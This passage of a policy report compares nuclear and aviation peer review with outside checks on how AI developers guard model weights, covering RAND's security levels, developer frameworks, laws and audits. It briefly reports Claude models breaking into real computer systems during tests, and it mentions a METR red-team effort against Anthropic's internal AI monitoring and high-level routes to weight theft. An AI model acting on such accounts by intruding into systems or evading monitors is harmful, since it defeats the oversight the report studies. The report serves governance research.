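| ICAO | Audits of all member states | The state in full; other states in outline | An alert to all other states | Better compliance, unevenly spread |

### INPO: private grades and public silence

American utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member, and their dues pay most of INPO's budget of about $110 million.

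INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in May 2026. A full review takes 18 to 25 experts, some of them on loan from other plants. They watch control room crews deal with simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that often exceed the federal rules. A smaller team visits about two years later. Between visits, plants send INPO operating data every month, so the reviewers don't rely only on what staff choose to tell them. If they find a large enough gap between the plant and the standards, they write up an "area for improvement", as INPO's Jeff Place explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

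The plant receives a score from 1 (best) to 5, and the team briefs the company's chief executive in person. As of about 2010, INPO's president also read out every site's score to all the chief executives at a private session of their yearly conference. An executive whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why immediately. A 5 meant problems serious enough for a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO named only the plants that had scored 1.

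These sessions gave senior people a reason to learn the details. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, ran dozens of power plants, only one of them nuclear. He admitted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was going on at the nuclear units but was less sure about two coal-fired ones.

The scores also affect insurance costs. Members have authorised INPO to give its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities jointly own. In 2010 the insurer charged lower premiums to plants with top scores. An owner that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had ever tried.

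INPO keeps its reports from the public but doesn't hide violations from the regulator, the NRC. It first tells the plant's managers about a reportable problem so that they can report it themselves. If they don't, and the plant has broken federal rules, INPO promises to make sure the NRC finds out. A member that ignores INPO's advice can expect a call from INPO's chief executive to its own, then an approach to its board, and eventually suspension.

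### What INPO achieved, and with whose help

INPO's best-known success needed the regulator. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, wrote an improvement plan in 1985, but in mid-1986 the NRC and INPO found new problems, and some of the old ones persisted. The NRC then ordered the plant shut. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. A year and a half of private criticism had not fixed the plant. But INPO's criticism of the restart plan probably hurt the executives more than the regulator's would have, because it came from their own industry.

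The wider record is good, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that links INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, credits the improvement since about 2000 to the utilities and the NRC as well as to INPO. Researchers can at least count shutdowns, which are far more common than thefts of nuclear material. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. A plant that follows INPO's advice can therefore expect to save money, while spending on better guards and locks rarely brings such visible savings.

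A serious near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is evidence against both INPO and the regulator. In March 2002, maintenance workers found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel (NRC, *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*). A task force concluded that the damage was preventable, and that the regulator, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up what they knew from other plants (*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*). Lochbaum (2016), in *Rapid Regulator Response*, points out that the NRC announced the plant's rating as a top performer on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how badly the corrosion had compromised safety. The NRC's power to close Davis-Besse was no help while it didn't know about the hole.

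Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the strength of the industry's safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections, so he has some interest in praising INPO. If the NRC inspects less, INPO may lose some of the backing that made its advice effective at Peach Bottom.

Companies with less to lose from one another's failures may also choose not to join. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main scholarly account of INPO, treats the success of its self-regulation as surprising. A large part of the explanation, as the title suggests, is that each utility's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country. Newcomers may not see their own futures as tied together in this way. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers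 by April 2026, although others were considering it. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, thought it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

### WANO: peer review across borders

The world's nuclear operators founded WANO in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. It now has 460 member units, including 60 under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. Its experts can work in countries whose governments are on poor terms with each other. For example, before Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, WANO spent two weeks reviewing it with experts from Hungary, Russia, Armenia, Iran and Ukraine, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. WANO also reviewed Iran's Bushehr plant in 2011, before the plant started up.

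Members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) have to host a review every four years and a follow-up two years after each one. Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes a confidential numerical rating that WANO gives to the plant's chief executive after each review. Some of WANO's recommendations are mandatory, and later teams check them, according to Jacques Regaldo, who became its chairman in 2013. But WANO works across dozens of legal systems and doesn't have a single regulator behind it, whereas the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does in the United States.

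WANO's own figures from 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident, show how far peer review can fall short. George Felgate, then its managing director, reported that every nuclear station in the world had hosted a review, but 21 had missed the goal of one every six years, and some had waited 10 to 13 years. The operators of about 30 reactors reported no events to other members, and reviewers kept finding the same faults. Of the most important events of 2010, 62% were directly related to experience that WANO had already collected, which means useful advice existed but had not been applied.

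Peer reviews did not prevent Fukushima either. The plant's owner, TEPCO, lists reviews by the IAEA, WANO and Japanese peers among its earlier efforts to improve. WANO added emergency preparedness and severe accident management to the scope of its reviews only after the accident, so earlier teams may have done their job properly without looking closely at what went wrong.

WANO then made reviews more frequent, and in 2013 Regaldo told the journalist Will Dalrymple that every reactor was reporting events. WANO has since begun collecting about 60 indicators from each unit every quarter, such as whether the maintenance backlog is growing (World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*). These changes should help WANO notice a decline between visits, but they are only indirect evidence that plants are safer.

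### ICAO: audits for everyone and alerts about a few

An airport's security matters to every country its flights reach. ICAO's *USAP Principles*, which govern its Universal Security Audit Programme, make all 193 member states subject to audits, and each state signs an agreement on how the audits work. This gives ICAO wider access than an IPPAS team has, but ICAO can't order a government to do anything, and the state still decides how to correct any fault.

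An ICAO aviation security audit is quite like an IPPAS mission. In November 2025 auditors spent two weeks in Thailand, where they visited the aviation authority, the immigration and customs services, an air traffic control centre and the airports of Bangkok and Chiang Mai. They compared what they saw with ICAO's security standards. ICAO keeps the full report confidential, but all other member states can see two charts on a secure website, one showing how well the state oversees aviation security and the other how far it complies with the standards. ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activity Process Reporting* (2024), a set of training slides, includes an example in which a country scores 100% for its legislation but 58% for quality control, which roughly means checking that people follow the rules. A foreign government can learn a good deal from those scores, but they don't reveal the specific weaknesses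 a terrorist could exploit.

ICAO has a faster procedure for what it calls a significant security concern. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* defines this as a case where the authorities let flights continue although basic protection, such as passenger screening, is not working, which creates an immediate risk. The procedure has five steps:

1. Within 15 days of the audit's closing meeting, a committee decides whether the concern is real, and ICAO notifies the state if it is.
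2. The state has up to 15 more days to fix the problem.
3. If it fails, ICAO tells all other member states that an unresolved concern exists, without giving the details.
4. If the problem remains after three months, ICAO also names the area of security it belongs to.
5. When the state reports a fix, ICAO sends a mission to check and then withdraws any notice.

The deadline puts pressure on the state before anyone else knows, because a government that acts within 15 days avoids the alert. ICAO doesn't tell other states how to respond to an alert, but they could, for example, search arriving passengers again or restrict flights. ICAO also refers states to a review board under its secretary general if they have confirmed concerns, keep postponing audits, or fail to submit a plan for corrections. The board can pass a case on to ICAO's governing council.

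Good results in a review can bring recognition or practical benefits. *ICAO acknowledges progress in safety and security practices in 14 countries* (Bielby, 2025) reported that seven states, including Angola, Kuwait and Moldova, had received certificates for progress in aviation security. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) offers a more useful benefit. Its *Aviation Security Audit Programme* explains that taking part helps states agree on one-stop security, which lets passengers screened at one airport change planes at another without being screened again. One government then relies on another's checks.

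ICAO's *The Second Cycle of USAP Audits* reports that states were generally closer to meeting the standards by the time of follow-up visits, although progress varied between regions and often between neighbouring states. Like IPPAS follow-up missions, these visits measured compliance rather than attacks prevented, and ICAO was in effect evaluating its own audit programme.

### How much to tell outsiders

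The choices about disclosure form a ladder, and each step up gives outsiders more.

| What the reviewer or host releases | What outsiders learn | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a visit took place | A WANO review that the operator keeps to itself |
| The fact of a visit | The dates and perhaps the team leader's name | A typical IAEA press release on an IPPAS mission |
| An agreed summary | The findings that the host is willing to share | The Dutch summary of the 2023 mission |
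| A graded result | How good the protection is, but not the details | INPO's scores; ICAO's charts |
| The full report | The findings and the reasons for them | The IAEA's 2023 review of Dutch nuclear safety regulation |

The main drawback of publishing reviews is lost candour, and WANO's leaders disagreed about whether to accept it. In June 2012 WANO's president, Vladimir Asmolov, called for the organisation to do so. Regaldo refused a year later, saying, "People say things differently when they know what they say is public." This is plausible, and INPO and WANO have both kept their reports private for decades, but it is the opinion of people who run confidential reviews rather than a measured result.

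The harm from grading also depends on how reviewers get their information. INPO can grade plants and still find some of their problems because it has monthly data and watches crews at work. If a shift supervisor doesn't mention a failing pump, the problem may still appear in the records. An IPPAS team normally accepts what the host tells it, so it would lose more if a grade made the host more guarded. A reviewer that wants to publish grades should probably obtain independent evidence first.

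A review's effect depends as much on who receives the results as on what they contain. INPO puts pressure on chief executives with scores that the public never sees. ICAO publishes the results of its safety audits and any serious safety concerns. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reported one such case. ICAO keeps its security audits confidential because, it explains, knowledge of the gaps could help people planning an attack. Even a grade alone could help them if it identified the weakest of several targets, so sharing results with governments through a secure website is a reasonable compromise, though it works less well if one of those governments is a possible attacker.

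An agreed summary avoids most of these risks, but the host has a reason to choose the flattering parts. The Nation published *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand’s aviation security standards* (2025) the day after the Thai audit ended. A country with a poor result would have had little reason to seek such coverage, so outsiders who know that a host could have released a grade may become suspicious if it stays silent.

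The lack of an ICAO alert is a mildly good sign, because every state is subject to audit and ICAO discloses any serious concern that remains unresolved. It suggests that auditors found no serious concern or that the state fixed it. Outsiders would learn much less from the same disclosure rule if it applied to IPPAS missions, because a country without an alert might have excellent security or might never have invited a team.

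### What an invitation tells outsiders

For most IPPAS missions, outsiders learn only that the visit happened. Whether this should reassure them depends on which hosts send invitations. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 200 possible hosts are well protected, and that 80% of the well-protected hosts would invite a review but only 30% of the others would. The team would receive 80 invitations from well-protected hosts and 30 from the rest. An outsider who hears that a host has invited a team can then raise the probability that it is well protected from 50% to 80/110, or about 73%. Only 20 of the 90 hosts that don't invite a team are well protected, so the probability for a host in that group falls to about 22%.

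The result depends on the ratio between the two invitation rates. Here it is 80 to 30, so good protection becomes about 2.7 times as likely as poor protection. If both groups invite teams equally often, outsiders learn nothing from an invitation, whatever the shared rate is. If poorly protected hosts invite teams more often because they need the help, an invitation is evidence of poor protection. With rates of 30% for well-protected hosts and 60% for poorly protected ones, the probability of good protection would fall to 33%.

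Nobody knows the real rates at which strong and weak hosts invite IPPAS missions. If hosting were rewarded, outsiders could also learn less from an invitation. For example, if insurers gave a discount for any invitation, and the rate among weak hosts rose from 30% to 70% while the rate among strong hosts stayed at 80%, an invitation would raise the probability that a host is strong only from 50% to 53%. The discount would still do some good, because more weak hosts would get advice.

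A grade can restore the information. Suppose a team gives a good grade to 90% of the well-protected hosts it visits and, by mistake, to 20% of the others. Under the original invitation rates, 72 well-protected hosts and 6 weak ones would receive a good grade, so a host with a good grade would have about a 92% chance of being well protected. If all 200 hosts had to accept a review, as ICAO's members do, outsiders would learn nothing from the visit itself, and a good grade would raise the probability from 50% to only 82%. But the team would give poor grades to 80 of the 100 weak hosts, compared with 24 under the voluntary system. The figures for mandatory review assume that reluctant hosts would show the team as much as willing ones, which is doubtful.

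## Who checks the security of AI developers today?

AI developers mostly check their own security. Some hire outside testers, and governments have begun to examine what new models can do, but no international body sends experts to review how a company protects its model weights. Such experts could use the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) from RAND's 2024 study, a scale that developers and their critics both use.

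### How RAND's scale works

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes by the resources and skills behind an operation, and defined a matching security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of RAND's suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
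| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Multifactor login; a record of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
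| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

The researchers also listed 38 routes by which attackers might reach the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories apply to any company with a computer network: unauthorised code, stolen credentials, faults in the access controls, and gaps that let an intruder bypass the main defences. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping or entry into isolated networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and staff who have been bribed, coerced or planted. The experts thought that eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible only for state-level attackers. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so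 a reviewer who checked only a developer's computers could miss a bribed engineer.

SL3 mainly adds defences against the developer's own employees. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. To reach SL3, a company gives fewer people access to the weights, requires more than one person to authorise sensitive actions, and watches for unusual behaviour. It also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and gives that team the design and the code. That attack is a much tougher test than an IPPAS mission, whose experts ask about simulated attacks but don't carry them out.

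At SL5, the developer keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. It escorts everyone who enters the secure area, and it builds its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

Each level combines the goal of stopping a certain class of attacker with a list of measures that experts think would achieve it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two honest reviewers could therefore agree on everything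 they saw at a company and still give it different levels.

The scale does have one advantage over nuclear practice. RAND's classes of attacker are public, so a developer can name the ones it plans to stop without revealing how. A state normally keeps its design basis threat secret, so outsiders don't know which attackers its sites are prepared for.

### A draft standard for SL5

The most detailed attempt to turn part of the scale into a standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. It works with about 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published as a draft in March 2026, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

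Under the draft, a developer would keep its most important weights in closed-off enclaves within an isolated network. A physical limit on the data leaving each enclave would prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences failed. Staff would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted drives. The limit might make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, which the draft lists as an open question. The draft also goes beyond RAND's original concern with theft by covering research secrets as well as weights, and by aiming to prevent tampering and disruption.

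The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to adopt all this now. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised chips. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also worked on the RAND study, proposes a national effort in the United States to reach the same level.

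The draft is less demanding about who does the checking. Its building rules borrow from the US standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, but it makes the company's own chief security officer or site manager responsible for accrediting the building. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief are among the people thanked in the draft, though this doesn't commit either company to the standard.

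### What developers say about their own level

Anthropic has been unusually frank about which attackers it can't stop. It calls its current protections ASL-3, a label from its own system that is distinct from RAND's SL3. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, the company designed these protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer is currently secure against those insiders and states.

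ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined in its February 2026 risk report as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 is meant to cover disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 seems to fall short of the full SL3 goal.

The August report also weakens Anthropic's objection to RAND's low December assessment of its security, because the company had already conceded much the same point about state hackers.

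The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. For the weapons risk, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises ambitious projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, but doesn't promise a particular level of security.

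An earlier, stricter version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind less careful developers. That is a real problem for a company acting alone, but the change leaves outsiders with fewer firm promises to check.

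Google DeepMind numbers its security levels to match RAND's, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it follows RAND's goals and principles, not the specific measures. The evaluation scored this part of Google's framework at 63% and criticised the phrase "generally aligned" as vague. In April 2026 Google raised its standard for models that people could misuse to "Security Level 2+", which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. RAND deals with both threats at SL3, so the number alone doesn't show how Google compares with other companies.

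Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows a model to go ahead without the recommended security if the company judges the model's protection adequate, for example because it matches what other developers give to similar models. If the whole industry had weak security, every developer could pass that test.

For OpenAI, the recent public evidence comes from outside the company, in the same December reviews that gave Anthropic a low rating.

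The scale applies differently to the leading Chinese developers that publish their weights, such as Zhipu with its GLM models. For these developers, security matters before a model is released and for any model they decide not to release. Reviewers would first need to ask such a developer which models it intends to protect.

### Who has tested these claims?

Outsiders have examined several parts of Anthropic's work, but readers can learn little from the public results about how well it protects its model weights. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The certificate shows that an accredited body approved how the company organises its AI work, but it does not show that the weights are safe from theft.

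In a more thorough test in February and March 2026, according to rud.is, a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The test was hands-on, but it covered only the monitoring of AI models, which is one part of the company's security.

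Anthropic has also let an outside reviewer disagree with it in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) used unpublished company material and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. An IPPAS team can give a government such a finding only in a confidential report. However, METR was reviewing an argument about what models might do, not how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

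Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

When a review does take place, the rules are fairly strict. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete text, and publishes its comments without confidential details. But the policy calls for expertise in testing dangerous capabilities and doesn't specifically require expertise in preventing theft. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked.

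Readers of the public reports can't check a developer's security themselves. Anthropic lists ten measures that protect its model weights, such as requiring a second person to approve access and limiting outgoing data. In the August report, it blacked out caveats to six of the ten, and readers can't tell which six. It has a good reason, since the caveats might help a thief. But readers who don't know where a measure fails can't judge how much protection it gives.

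One incident shows why a company's own monitoring may not be enough. In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a software flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, which they could access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did not learn of the problem until it received an outside tip. The company then shut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors could use the models but never had access to the weights, so this failure was much less serious than a theft.

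A reviewer would also have to look beyond the developer's offices. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are only as safe as the cloud companies that host them. The critic believed Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies even at those companies, and thought it probably couldn't. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied to the post, but the critic was unsure what to make of his reply. The dispute is hard to settle from outside because it depends on the cloud companies' arrangements, which neither they nor Anthropic can safely publish in full.

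### Testing a model is a different job

Governments have much more experience of testing models than of checking how developers guard them. The British government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the American government has since set up an interagency task force to do more of this testing.

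These tests might show that a model can help someone write malicious code or make a weapon. A government can use that result to judge how much harm a stolen copy could do, but not how hard the model would be to steal.

The same goes for most private evaluators. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic announced plans for an independent review by METR (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). That review concerns how models behave and how companies test them.

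Outside testing can make theft more likely. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, consulted 39 experts and identified seven kinds of risk from giving evaluators access, including theft of the model and of login details. They found that developers restrict access because of such fears, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. A security reviewer wouldn't necessarily need the model's weights, but would probably want to see network plans and the results of past attacks, which could be almost as useful to a thief.

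### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and for the buildings and machines that hold them. One way to show compliance is to follow a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and choose security measures to match.

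The code provides for independent security reviews in some circumstances but doesn't require every company to have one. Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets summaries at most. The office has some power to ask for more information, but much of its evidence still comes from the companies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, and how much they use outsiders to assess their most serious risks. They can leave out details that would harm security. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework.

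The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a theft with no known victims might therefore have nothing to report under that heading.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law and was due to take effect in January 2027. It also does not require an outside audit. None of the three sets of rules gives a foreign government the right to see the results of a security review.

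### RAND's four options for Washington

The American government could go further. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American schemes for enforcing security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sets out four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Who would check | What happens to a company that falls short | Expected security |
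|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Government inspectors and testers | Penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High |
| Approval to sell to the government | An outside assessor | Loss of approval | Medium |
| Certification by the industry | An outside auditor, then an industry committee | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium to low |
| Voluntary cooperation | No formal check | Nothing formal | Low |

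The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measured results. The approaches rated as achieving the most would also burden companies the most. Only legal standards would cover every developer of high-risk models and give the regulator enough power to demand protection against attacks by states. Government inspectors could visit in person and try to break into the company's systems. A company could avoid the second approach by not selling to the government, and an industry body might keep its standards low to attract members.

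Voluntary cooperation is the closest of the four approaches to an IPPAS mission. The researchers expect the least from it, but they still see some value in it. The government could share intelligence about attackers, help companies vet their staff, and offer its own experts to test their defences. A company may badly want this help because it can't easily get it elsewhere. IPPAS hosts sometimes have a similar motive.

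### Private audits and their levels of assurance

Private auditors could start sooner, because they don't need a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. The audits would cover the theft of models and user data, along with three other kinds of risk, and would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

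The proposal's most useful idea for a security review is its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas RAND's levels describe how strong a developer's defences are.

| Level | What it means | Feasible in early 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice; the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Yes |
| AAL-2 | More inside information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
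| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | No |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out any deception that would matter to the result | No |

A company might claim strong defences but support the claim with a weak audit. A report that a developer had reached SL3, based on interviews and documents the company had chosen, would justify less confidence than a report of SL2 from auditors who had tested the controls themselves. An IPPAS team that accepts its host's information at face value would probably rank near the bottom for rigour, though its site visits give it some independent evidence.

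The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general. The two highest levels need new methods, and the paper calls for leading developers to help test some of them. Until those methods exist, no auditor can promise to catch a company determined to hide a serious weakness.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version, which is more than most IPPAS hosts release. The auditors would also set conditions under which their conclusions lapse, because a company can change its systems within days. For instance, an audit of weight security might need to expire when the developer moves its models to a new data centre.

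One weakness of the plan is that auditors have a reason to be lenient if the developer pays them and can choose among them. Brundage and his co-authors suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and other ways of paying auditors. Brundage, the main author, has an interest in the idea because he works at AVERI, an institute that promotes this kind of auditing. Most of the other authors work elsewhere, but they and their organisations don't necessarily endorse every claim.

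### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even with good access rules, an auditor needs employees who will speak openly. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how safe employees feel doing so. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute that month.

OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR took place, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages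 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders don't know what information the researchers shared or what their instructions were, so they can't tell which account is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about who may disclose them, and a security reviewer should want those rules enforced. But another engineer who knows of a weakness in how the weights are protected, and is unsure what the rules allow, now has more reason not to tell an outside evaluator.

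The law gives such an engineer only partial protection. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but it doesn't extend this protection to reports made to private evaluators. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff who report breaches of the policy internally, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Even so, an employee might hesitate to show a visitor a list of unfixed faults.

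Officials who meet an IPPAS team are in a safer position because their government invited the team and agreed beforehand what to discuss. They may still play down a problem to avoid embarrassment, but they are unlikely to lose their jobs for answering a question within the agreed scope.

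## How far does the nuclear comparison hold for model weights?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works note that AI is intangible software, develops unusually fast and is largely in private hands. They also note that compliance with AI rules is hard to verify, and that governments don't agree about the risks of AI as they did about nuclear risks after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

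Much of this debate is about an "IAEA for AI" that would set standards and monitor compliance. A voluntary security review is far less ambitious, so some of the usual objections don't apply to it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), for example, points out that safeguards inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. That is a serious problem for a body that must certify what models can do, but IPPAS teams don't depend on such measurements, and experts could use the same methods to review an AI developer's security.

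### A short list of hosts

One argument for the comparison is that few organisations would need review. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency much stronger than IPPAS and reckons it could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. Belfield argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Training a frontier model also takes huge amounts of equipment and electricity, which are hard to hide. Belfield therefore rejects the objection that AI is intangible, which may be true of the finished model but not of the process that produces it.

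This answer works better for Belfield's purpose than for protecting weights. Belfield wants governments to know who is training large models, and a data centre that uses as much power as a city is easy to find. But protecting weights means preventing theft of the finished model, which Belfield concedes may be intangible. Many more places could also run a stolen copy than could have trained the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud services with suitable chips in 30 countries.

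But the short list of companies does help. Five visits a year, about the recent pace of IPPAS, would cover ten AI developers every two years. The list might be shorter still, since some developers publish all their weights and have none to keep secret. Most of the others come under very few governments. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. A review programme could therefore cover most of the important developers with the consent of two governments, but it would lose much of its value if either refused.

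Belfield's argument would be weaker if extra computing power stopped producing better models, or if new methods made training much cheaper or easier to spread across many sites. More organisations could then build frontier models, which would add to the list of hosts, but the companies already on it would still need good security.

### What developers have in common with nuclear sites

Another similarity is that a theft can harm people in countries that had no say in the security. Weights are easier to move across borders, since a thief can send them over a network but has to carry plutonium. The dangers of plutonium are well known, while the damage from a stolen model is less certain because it depends on the model and who is using it. Foreign governments would therefore have a strong interest in the security of some models and hardly any in others.

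In both fields, the host also understands its own systems best. A power plant's staff know its layout and routines, and a developer's engineers know software that they may have written themselves. Visitors would need months to learn as much, so it makes sense for them to point out a problem and let the host choose the solution. The drawback in both fields is that visitors who depend on the host's knowledge will tend to share its mistakes.

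Experts can often discuss how to protect a secret without seeing it. The IAEA says one goal of IPPAS is to discuss best practice with foreign experts. The team that visited Sandia in 2024 could review a facility at a weapons laboratory without studying warheads. Visitors to an AI developer could also ask who approves access to the weights, and how the company vets those people, without opening the file.

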